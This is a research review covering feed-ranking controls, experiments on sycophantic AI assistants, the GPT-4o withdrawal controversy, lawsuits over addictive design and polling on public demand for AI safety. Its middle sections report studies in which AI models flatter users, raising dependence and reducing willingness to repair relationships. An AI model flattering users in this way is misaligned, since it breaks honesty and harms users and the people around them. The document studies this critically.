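In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed participants their usual X feed beside one re-ranked by values they had chosen. The feeds were unlabelled, and participants were asked to pick out the re-ranked one. They could do this, but it was harder when they had combined several values. Users might therefore give a platform little credit for honouring a complicated request. The experiments did not test whether people would keep using such a feed.

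Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, followed 15 people who used a browser extension with YouTube Shorts for ten days. Everyone could say what they wanted to see more or less of and have the extension adjust their feed. For one group, the extension also showed short questions while they scrolled, suggested new preferences and adjusted the feed automatically. The other group had to initiate any changes themselves.

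| | With prompts and automatic adjustment | On their own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined a preference, on average | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed they wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

People who received no help were more likely to forget that the extension existed, so a platform shouldn't take unused controls as a sign that its users are content. Among those who received help, the videos they wanted made up a larger share of their viewing time than of their feed, so their behaviour largely matched their wishes once those videos were available. With only 15 people, the exact figures are very uncertain.

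Giving people what they ask for can also have a downside. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, users saw less anger but also fewer tweets from the other political side.

### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which users of a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

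Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality. In the experiments that compared the two kinds of AI directly, they also trusted the sycophantic one more and were 13% more willing to use it again. People who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic AI felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving AI, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

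Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody knowingly chose flattery over candour. Some described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "honest". They may have wanted impartial advice and believed they were getting it. Because the other AI disapproved of what participants had done, the results could reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In the study, 500 people talked briefly about a personal situation with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely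 to say it gave the most useful advice.

In a separate study by the same team, people said they valued emotional support and reassurance much more from those close to them than from AI. Many may not go to an assistant for comfort but still like getting it.

The team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI talked to it in 12 sessions about situations where they might be about to act unwisely. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of seven), though they spent as much time with others. The difference is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow, but a user would have trouble noticing it or tracing it to her assistant.

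Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found much less demand for flattery. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Before some of these decisions, they talked to either a standard chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The standard chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information.

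Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the evidence for this last difference is weak. They had some reason to answer carefully, because the researchers sometimes gave them the chatbot they asked for.

| Experiment | Topic | Alternative to the sycophantic AI | Which people preferred |
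|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | An AI that disapproved | The sycophantic AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Neutral and challenging AIs | The sycophantic AI |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | A mildly sycophantic AI | The alternative, by a little |

These results are compatible. People may like an assistant to take their side, especially in a quarrel, without wanting ever more agreement. They may also care more about information when they are investing money than when they want to hear that they were right.

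### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. It had already withdrawn the sycophantic April update to GPT-4o, but many people were still attached to the model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI said it would bring the model back, and it did so for paying subscribers.

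OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to other models. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, though software developers could still use it. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company said that improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had made the change viable, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT less than a month after GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own replacements for GPT-4o.

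The 0.1% figure understates how many people would have liked to keep the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers, who had to select it. But it suggests that most people either preferred the newer models or didn't mind the change. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who didn't know which model they were using, were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for GPT-5.2 again than for GPT-4o.

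People may have protested because they wanted a system that flattered them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. If so, users' loyalty came partly from the behaviour that critics wanted to remove.

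The other explanation is that people valued warmth and continuity, and critics mistook this for a love of flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it. They complained about losing it without notice and having no choice, which they could resent whether or not the model had flattered them. Some also found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 15% were about people's experiences with the model, and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

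Posts like these can't settle the question, because people who enjoy having an AI agree with them may sincerely call it warm. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied the tone of the replies and their agreement with the user independently. Agreement raised people's ratings of quality, but a warmer, more human tone had no significant effect. This suggests that agreement itself appeals to people, but reading one reply to an imaginary dispute is very different from talking to the same assistant for a year. A better test would offer GPT-4o's admirers a version that kept its tone and memory but told them when they were wrong.

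Each explanation is probably true of some users. A novelist could have signed the petition because they had lost a familiar writing partner, and someone else because they had lost constant approval.

### Conflicting wishes

Even if companies followed people's stated wishes perfectly, they could not satisfy everyone with one assistant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking people in 75 countries wrote a few sentences telling an AI how it should always behave.

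Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value passed 23%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted facts that other people would find unpopular or politically incorrect. An assistant that followed expert opinion on a disputed question would satisfy the first group but might look biased to the other two.

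People disagreed more openly about how human an assistant should seem. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted it to seem human, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. One person wanted it to "validate why I may feel certain ways", while others wanted it to stay impersonal. Among the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected to them, often as censorship.

These percentages show what came to mind as respondents wrote a short answer, not that half of them were indifferent to truth. Two people who classified the same answers also agreed only moderately. But respondents did disagree with each other, and training on a single average of people's ratings would hide that.

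Letting people choose a style could settle the disagreement about warmth, but it would help less when people ask for honesty and then prefer agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three styles, most picked the sycophantic one.

### Can the market reward alignment?

Customers can reward a company for qualities they notice when they choose. If an assistant books the wrong flights or writes programs that crash, people have a reason to switch. People's preference for GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o suggests they can also recognize some improvements without knowing which model they are using.

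Flattery is harder for the market to correct. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to correct it, because users prefer sycophantic answers and developers train models to satisfy users. Conlon and Schwardmann found that all 102 other models they tested, from 17 companies, were sycophantic, but that models had become no more so since 2024. Competition may therefore keep flattery near the level users like, which isn't necessarily the level that serves them best. Companies could hold it there for years without anyone complaining.

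Some of the harm also falls on people who are not customers. If an assistant persuades a woman that she owes her sister no apology, the sister bears part of the harm but can't cancel the woman's subscription. Better information would help the woman judge the advice, but she might still prefer the assistant that takes her side.

The dispute over GPT-4o shows that paying customers can change a company's decision quickly when they notice a loss and complain together. People who receive slightly worse advice each week have no sudden loss to react to. One of Kim and colleagues' participants suggested that platforms charge for a better feed. That would give a company less reason to maximize advertising, but if it still judged its product by time spent or immediate ratings, it could mistake temptation or flattery for good service.

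## What have beliefs about feeds led people, companies and lawmakers to do?

People have protested against feeds, organized to manipulate them and sued the companies that run them. Companies have responded mainly by adding settings, and lawmakers and courts mainly by restricting what minors can use. Few of these changes affect what engineers train a feed to maximize. Users' beliefs contributed to the pressure for change, but leaked documents and lawsuits seem to have done more to bring about binding rules.

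### The #RIPTwitter protest

In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon rank tweets by relevance instead of showing the newest first. The report was false, but tens of thousands of people protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz analysed 102,827 of their tweets in *Algorithms ruin everything*, classifying 10,050 by hand and training software on these to classify the rest.

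Of the hand-classified tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive. Only 23% expressed a folk theory, even though the researchers counted remarks as vague as the one in their paper's title. Most of these theories were only that an algorithm would make things worse, replace chronological order or turn Twitter into Facebook. The rest were about what the algorithm would favour.

| What people thought the algorithm would favour | Tweets, out of 10,050 |
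|---|---|
| Popular posts or accounts | 270 |
| Whatever Twitter wanted people to see | 266 |
| Whatever Twitter thought the user wanted to see | 181 |

The second theory is close to a belief about the company's aim. The third comes closest to describing a training target, since it covers guesses that Twitter would choose tweets by measuring clicks or page views. Only 126 tweets, or 1.5% of those that expressed a reaction, called the change a way to make more money.

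More detailed theories came with more specific complaints. People who were simply furious tended to describe the algorithm as a vague outside force. Among those who complained about money and expressed a theory, 69% thought Twitter would show people what it wanted them to see. A detailed theory may help people say what they object to, but DeVito and colleagues point out that people could also invent a theory to justify an objection they already had. Both measures also came from the same tweet, so a more detailed tweet was likely to score as more specific on both.

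In many of the specific complaints, users asked Twitter to keep chronological order because it let them follow live events. One user joked that Twitter would show cat pictures before getting to the earthquake. Keeping the old order would have satisfied these people whatever the new algorithm was meant to maximize. The rumour was false, so we can't credit the protest with stopping the change. By 2023, Twitter did have an algorithmic feed.

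### How fans try to steer rankings

Fans of pop stars have acted on their theories more than most users have. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years with 43 organizers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, some with more than a million followers. The organizers believe brands and television producers look at a star's social media numbers before hiring the star, so they direct other fans to like, share, comment and replay.

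Fans call working out a ranking system "decoding". They collect tutorials from rival fan clubs, try out the advice, keep what seems to work and publish their own instructions. One organizer heard from an employee of Weibo's parent company that a topic was more likely to trend if fans interacted with the post at the top of it. Her fan club tried this and the topic trended for about two hours. She declared the new tutorial useful, though she had no way of knowing whether the topic would have trended anyway.

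Fan clubs can reach opposite conclusions about how to get their views counted on YouTube. One organizer believed that the platform counts at most five views of a video per day from a logged-in user. The Chinese fans she organizes often watch more than that, so they log out, while international fan clubs tell people to stay logged in so that each view counts. Both approaches could make sense if she is right about the limit.

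The organizers guess that about 10% of a club's followers join in on an ordinary day, up to 20% for an important event such as an album release, and only 3–5% for complicated tasks. The researchers took part in the liking and reposting and sometimes influenced the organizers' plans, so they were not neutral observers.

Platforms have changed their systems in response to fans who manipulate rankings. In December 2020, Weibo moved entertainment topics to a separate trending list, and it has repeatedly revised how it ranks comments. In 2023, the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to push songs up its chart. The fans understood that these rankings rewarded recorded actions, but they used this knowledge to promote a star rather than to get rankings that served users better. Their success made the rankings a worse guide to what people liked, as Goodhart's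 law predicts.

### When can users change what others see?

Some users boost posts for less selfish reasons, such as because they believe TikTok suppresses marginalized creators. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. The paper also uses game theory to work out when this can succeed.

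In the paper's model, a recommender learns from a table of how much each user engages with each item. It can't learn every pattern, so it keeps the strongest ones and discards those below a threshold. This can remove a small group's tastes, even if the company wants to serve everyone well.

Suppose 100 users each give a popular book a rating of 1, and nine others each give a niche book the same rating. In the model, the strength of a pattern (its "singular value") is the square root of the number of users, so the two strengths are 10 and 3. If the threshold is 4, the system discards the weaker pattern and recommends the popular book to everyone. Now suppose some of the 100 users help the other nine by giving the niche book a rating of 0.8, although they have no interest in it.

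| Majority users who help | Strength of the weaker pattern | What the nine niche readers get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | The popular book |
| 10 | 3.83 | The popular book |
| 20 | 4.32 | The niche book |

Ten helpers are too few to make a difference, but 20 get the nine readers the book they want without making anyone else worse off. If those 20 rated the niche book above 1, however, the system would treat it as the book they prefer and recommend it to them too.

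Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea by training book recommenders on data from 85,238 Goodreads users. In some versions, they altered the data to look as if most readers of popular books had boosted ten lesser-known authors. Readers who liked those authors then received far more accurate recommendations, while overall accuracy barely fell. For one author, the share of interested readers who got the right recommendation rose from 10% to 100%, though the test included only 21 such readers.

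The researchers simulated 80% of the popular-book readers taking part, far more than the 10–20% that fan organizers say they can mobilize. The researchers expect smaller groups to succeed too, but did not test them.

Boosting also doesn't change the training target. The 20 helpers in the example improve the feed for nine people by adding 16 units of engagement (20 × 0.8), so their protest benefits a platform that values total engagement.

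### What companies changed

User complaints led Facebook to change its News Feed soon after launching it in 2006, though the complaints were about privacy. People were used to their updates appearing only on certain pages, and objected when the feed began showing those updates to all their contacts. As DeVito and colleagues recount, Facebook apologized, re-engineered the feed and relaunched it.

Instagram took much longer to respond. It faced a backlash when it dropped chronological order in 2016, but did not restore it as an option until March 2022. Its head, Adam Mosseri, had told a Senate hearing in December 2021 that the option was coming, after Frances Haugen leaked internal documents from its parent company, now called Meta. The timing suggests that political pressure led to the change after years of complaints had failed, though Instagram may have had other reasons.

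Newer controls let users correct a feed without leaving it. Instagram announced a reset button for recommendations in November 2024, and in December 2025 it introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows people their inferred interests and lets them add or remove topics. A reset makes the system start again with less evidence about the user, while the topic list gives it better evidence. Neither requires a new training target, so someone who asks for more pottery may still get whichever pottery videos she is most likely to watch to the end. Such controls also work only if people use them, and Barua and colleagues' YouTube experiment found that people rarely do so without a prompt.

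Companies have also changed what their algorithms aim for, but users' demands for a better objective were seldom the obvious reason. In 2018, Facebook chose to reward comments as part of its own plan for "meaningful social interactions". X's rule against counting replies to posts that solicit them and Melon's rule on muted plays were defences against manipulation.

Users have more influence when they can withhold something a company needs. Xiao and colleagues cite a protest in which the leaders of 2,278 Reddit communities helped cut millions of readers off from large parts of the site, and Reddit agreed to negotiate. By contrast, more than 99% of Change.org petitions for better privacy fail.

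### Laws that define a feed by its data

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things about someone. This lets adults as well as children opt out of personalized ranking. But a platform could comply by offering a feed of the posts with the most comments overall, which would still reward engagement.

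New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The laws define these feeds mainly by their use of information about the user or her device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts she chose to follow. A feed that uses a girl's history to pick videos she is later glad she watched could therefore count as addictive, while one that shows every child the day's most infuriating posts might not. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand against an industry challenge, but blocked its rule on displaying like counts. New York's law could not take effect until the state finalized detailed rules, which its attorney general proposed the same month.

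These definitions are easier to enforce than a ban on maximizing engagement, because a regulator can check what data a feed uses more easily than what its model has learned. They address privacy and age more directly than they address what the feed is trained to do.

### The trials over addictive design

In the lawsuits that reached trial in 2026, plaintiffs made a more direct claim about what companies were trying to do. A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube on 25 March, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) says the jury held them liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. The judge let the verdict stand in June. The companies appealed the $6 million award in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social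 Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

A rural school district in Kentucky was due to bring the first of about 1,200 similar cases to trial in June. It wanted more than $60 million for a programme to help pupils with the mental health and learning problems it blamed on social media. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube all settled in May for undisclosed sums. The money the district sought would not by itself have changed how any feed works.

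The largest case began in August, when more than two dozen states took Meta to trial. According to Law360's *'Profits Won'*, the states' lawyer told the jury that Meta had put profits over safety in a long effort to hook children, while Meta said its safety practices were the best in the industry. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) also lists allegations that Meta had misled the public about risks to children and had collected data from under-13s without proper parental consent. Only the claim about hooking children concerns what Meta wanted its products to do.

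Meta settled on 26 August. PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge signed the agreement the same day and that it gives the company six months to change its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms, which apply to users under 18.

| Term | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit and overnight block, unless a parent lifts them | Time spent |
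| No notifications at night or during school hours by default | Prompts to return |
| Hidden like counts and no cosmetic-surgery filters | Social comparison |
| Checks to detect under-18s and remove under-13s | Who can use the service, and how |
| Faster responses to reports of harmful posts | Content |
| Independent auditor and a ban on misleading safety claims | Oversight and honesty |
| Option of a non-personalized feed | How the system selects posts |

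Only the last term concerns how posts are chosen, and it leaves the personalized feed in place. Meta says teenagers will be able to make the non-personalized feed their default, and parents will be able to require it. The two-hour limit caps what Meta can gain from a teenager's attention, but Meta can still rank posts by predicted engagement during that time.

Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The average annual payment is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. If other platforms accept similar terms, the total rises to $17.1 billion and the daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour. This condition addresses a real problem, since teenagers who reach one company's limit may switch to a competitor.

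EPIC, an American privacy group, called the settlement an important step but wants a different kind of feed. Its model law would, by default, limit platforms to personalizing everyone's feeds with data that reflects preferences the user has expressed. Adults could opt in to an engagement-driven feed. The model law comes closer than the settlement to demanding that feeds serve what people say they want, and it would cover adults too.

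### Did users' beliefs cause the pressure?

Many Americans were unhappy with social media before the Haugen leaks. Hendrix (2022), in *Survey*, reports a Gallup and Knight Foundation poll of 10,226 adults that finished weeks before the first newspaper story based on the leaked documents. In it, 53% said social media had a negative impact on them, and 62% said elected officials paid too little attention to technology.

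But Republicans worried more about privacy, free expression and the power of technology companies, and Democrats more about misinformation and abuse, so this discontent was not a shared demand for feeds with better objectives. The poll's reported questions were about these topics rather than what feeds are built to maximize.

The states' case has a clearer origin. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), it grew out of an investigation that followed newspaper reports, beginning with the *Wall Street Journal*'s in 2021. Those reports drew on Haugen's documents. A mother might have believed for years that Instagram was built to hook her daughter, but she couldn't learn from her daughter's feed what Meta's managers knew. The states needed evidence of what the managers knew to argue that the company had hidden it.

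Public opinion may still have mattered. Most state attorneys general are elected, so they had reason to expect suing an unpopular company would win votes. Parents and jurors are also ordinary people with beliefs about feeds, though the jurors in these trials heard far more evidence than most users will.

Legal action also influences what people believe about feeds. Someone who told a pollster in September 2026 that feeds are designed to addict children might have noticed this herself or read about the settlement. A survey taken after the trials therefore can't show that such beliefs led to them.

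## Does public demand for safer AI rest on beliefs about what AI is trying to do?

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and large majorities want safety rules for it. The reasons they give include job losses, privacy, distrust of AI companies and fear that AI will escape human control. Pollsters have seldom asked what people think AI systems are trying to achieve, so there is little evidence on whether such beliefs make people want safer AI.

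### How much demand is there?

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In that survey, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports similar results from February, with 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly, though 16% chose the option of saying they weren't sure. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said too fast.

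Few of these people want AI abandoned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a September survey that offered four options for what AI companies should do. In that survey, 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), almost half of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

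Two other results come closer to a demand for alignment than the wish for slower AI, which people may hold for other reasons. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development".

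### From agreeing with a pollster to doing something

Many respondents may not have seen the delay mentioned in the Quinnipiac question as a drawback, since people who already think AI is moving too fast give up nothing by accepting it. Support may weaken when pollsters raise less welcome trade-offs. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, in which people wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far regulation should go.

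A high rating for an issue also does not mean that it will decide anyone's vote. AP-NORC's respondents rated each aim of AI policy separately, so they could call human control, jobs and the environment all very important without ranking any of them against rent or health care. Even voters who care most about AI would have trouble deciding which party to support. In the same survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, and the rest were split. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 51% favoured the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

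People also disagree about who should act. When Fox News polled voters in December 2025, eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee itself, 26% preferred state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Whichever of these a politician proposed, it would not be the first choice of most voters who favoured caution.

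Concern doesn't stop people from using AI either. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults in the Pew survey used chatbots, while 40% expected AI to harm society. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily AI users were worried about it. This need not be hypocrisy, since giving up a chatbot does as little to slow AI's development as quitting a feed does to improve public debate.

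### Jobs, privacy and control

The Fox News poll in April asked voters whether AI helps or hurts in several areas of life. They were most negative about privacy, where 63% said it hurts and 13% said it helps. On job creation, the figures were 56% and 21%. They were less negative about their own lives, where 30% said AI hurts, 26% said it helps and 43% said it makes no difference. Much of the worry is therefore about AI's effects on the country rather than effects people have noticed on themselves. A belief that a chatbot flatters its user would probably fall under daily or personal life. Apart from competition with other countries, those were the areas where opinion was most evenly divided.

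For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed some of the people AP-NORC had surveyed. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare assignments, wanted the government to protect children and privacy. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, thought AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but the pace of its development didn't bother her.

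Reporters choose whom to quote, so three interviews can't show how common these reasons are. But they illustrate how people with different concerns can give a pollster the same answer. "Keeping AI under human control" could appeal to Theusch because he imagines a hostile machine, and to someone else because she wants a human to decide on her mortgage. A third person might want the government to control AI companies.

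In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Limits on who can use AI and for what might satisfy the first group but would do little to reassure the second, which needs some guarantee about how the systems behave when nobody is misusing them. Respondents had to choose one concern, so these figures don't show how many were worried about both. CBS News found in September that most Americans did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

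It is also unclear what people mean by "AI" when they answer survey questions. In February, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked respondents for the first type of AI they thought of, and 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and only 2% named social media. Fewer than 1% named AI agents, although agents may have become more familiar since the Hugging Face hack in July. If few people think of their social media feeds as AI, public demand for safer AI probably doesn't come directly from people's theories about their feeds.

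### Do pollsters ask about goals?

The best evidence on what people think AI companies want comes from a survey of 2,064 adults that CBS News (2026) conducted with YouGov in May. It asked whether companies and developers were encouraging AI's use for each of four reasons. Of the respondents, 78% said one reason was to give themselves more power, 78% to replace human workers, 71% to advance science and medicine, and 68% to make tasks easier for people. Because 78% and 68% total 146%, at least 46% must have chosen both power and making tasks easier. Many people evidently think a company can serve both its customers and itself, much as users of feeds often hold both views at once.

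Beliefs about companies' motives differed only modestly by party, with 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans accepting the desire for power as a motive. Among white respondents, the share was almost the same for those with a college degree (82%) and those without (79%).

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", which could match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and rated several risks as reasons not to develop it. One risk concerned the systems' own goals. 64% rated "systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways" a good reason, and 20% rated it a bad one.

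That was the highest figure for any of the six risks, but the lowest was 59%, with concentration of wealth and power at 63% and mass unemployment at 61%. People seem to have found all the risks about equally convincing, and the description they had already been given included the claim that such systems can "independently pursue complex goals". The result shows that most people accept the concern when someone suggests it, but they may not have it in mind when they say AI is moving too fast.

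| What pollsters asked about | Result | Closest meaning of "objective" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI companies want more power (CBS News) | 78% yes | Company aim |
| Whether systems pursuing their goals harmfully is a reason not to build them (Future of Life Institute) | 64% a good reason | Learned goal |
| Whether human misuse or autonomous agents are more worrying (Quinnipiac) | 52% misuse, 33% agents | None directly, though the second answer may reflect a fear about learned goals |

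None of these poll questions is about what developers train AI to do. A pollster could ask whether developers reward chatbots for accurate answers, for answers people like, or for keeping people talking. Campaigners are more specific about AI's goals. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, includes in its summary of the case for regulation the claim that advanced models "already pursue goals their operators did not set". Voters can support the regulation such groups propose without having heard this argument.

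### What Germans and Americans want from AI services

The closest thing to a direct measure of stated demand for alignment is a survey of what people look for in an AI service, reported in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025). In March 2024, the survey asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important four criteria were "when choosing AI-enabled services", on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

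| Criterion | United States, average | Germany, average |
|---|---|---|
| The service is consistently accurate and reliable | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures prevent illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias ensure fairness between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| The AI aims to encourage positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People in both countries cared most about accuracy and safety, though Germans rated safety slightly above accuracy. The fourth criterion was the least popular, and it is the only one that gives the AI an aim of its own. Respondents may have disliked the idea of software that aims to improve society, or wondered who would decide which values were positive. They still rated this criterion above the midpoint of the scale.

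Americans rated accuracy 0.82 points higher than Germans did, reducing bias 0.65 points higher and safety 0.26 points higher, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in AI use, politics, age and other characteristics. The two groups did not reliably differ on social values. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that Americans have firmer expectations because AI plays a larger part in their lives. Only 10.8% of the Americans said they never used it, compared with 26.8% of the Germans. People who used AI more also rated all four criteria higher, and this link was much stronger in Germany. But the two samples came from different online survey companies, and people in different countries may use a seven-point scale differently, so part of the gap may be unrelated to AI.

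Women rated safety about half a point higher than men did, and reducing bias about a third of a point higher. Supporters of the US Democrats and the German Greens rated all four criteria higher than other people did.

People who strongly supported free speech unexpectedly attached more importance than others to making AI accurate, preventing harmful content and reducing bias. In earlier research, such people tended to resist the moderation of social media. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think they may not regard an AI's output as speech that deserves protection. If so, a company that assumed attitudes to social media moderation carry over to chatbots would misjudge what some of its customers want.

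The survey measures demand for good results more directly than demand for an AI with the right objective. A person could rate accuracy at 7 because she wants a competent assistant, without suspecting that hers might be trained to please her. Respondents could also call everything important without giving anything up. The survey had no question about whether they would accept an accurate answer that told them they were wrong, a situation in which people's stated wish for honesty conflicts with their liking for agreement.

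### Practitioners and the public

People who build AI and people who don't may want different things from it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared responses collected in 2025 from 76 practitioners in universities and industry and 212 members of the public. Most of the public (83%) thought AI was having a negative effect on society, as did 46% of the practitioners. And 56% of the public thought it brought no overall benefit in any of the areas listed, such as health care, research and education, compared with 21% of practitioners.

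The sharpest disagreement about how companies should behave was over training data. 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners said companies should not be allowed to train models on publicly available material without explicit consent. Only 4% of the public thought this should be allowed, compared with 31% of practitioners. This demand concerns how developers obtain data, so a company could meet it fully and still train its model to flatter people.

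The public were more sceptical than practitioners that AI can think or be conscious. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement, the public averaged 1.44 and practitioners 2.22. The public evidently had a very negative view of AI without believing it has a mind. The survey had no question about AI's goals, so it is unclear what they thought AI was trying to do.

Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. Most were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. A nationally representative sample would probably be less hostile to AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives.

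### Are people who understand AI more cautious?

If beliefs about how AI works affect what people demand, their demands should vary with how well they understand it. The Future of Life Institute's survey allows a rough comparison. The pollsters asked which of 16 things AI could already do, and sorted respondents by how many they got right. They also asked how companies should develop advanced AI. The last two columns give the percentage who thought it should never be developed, or only after developers have confirmed that they can control it and make it safe.

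| Score | Share of sample | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | 71% | 72% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 58% | 64% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 45% | 49% |

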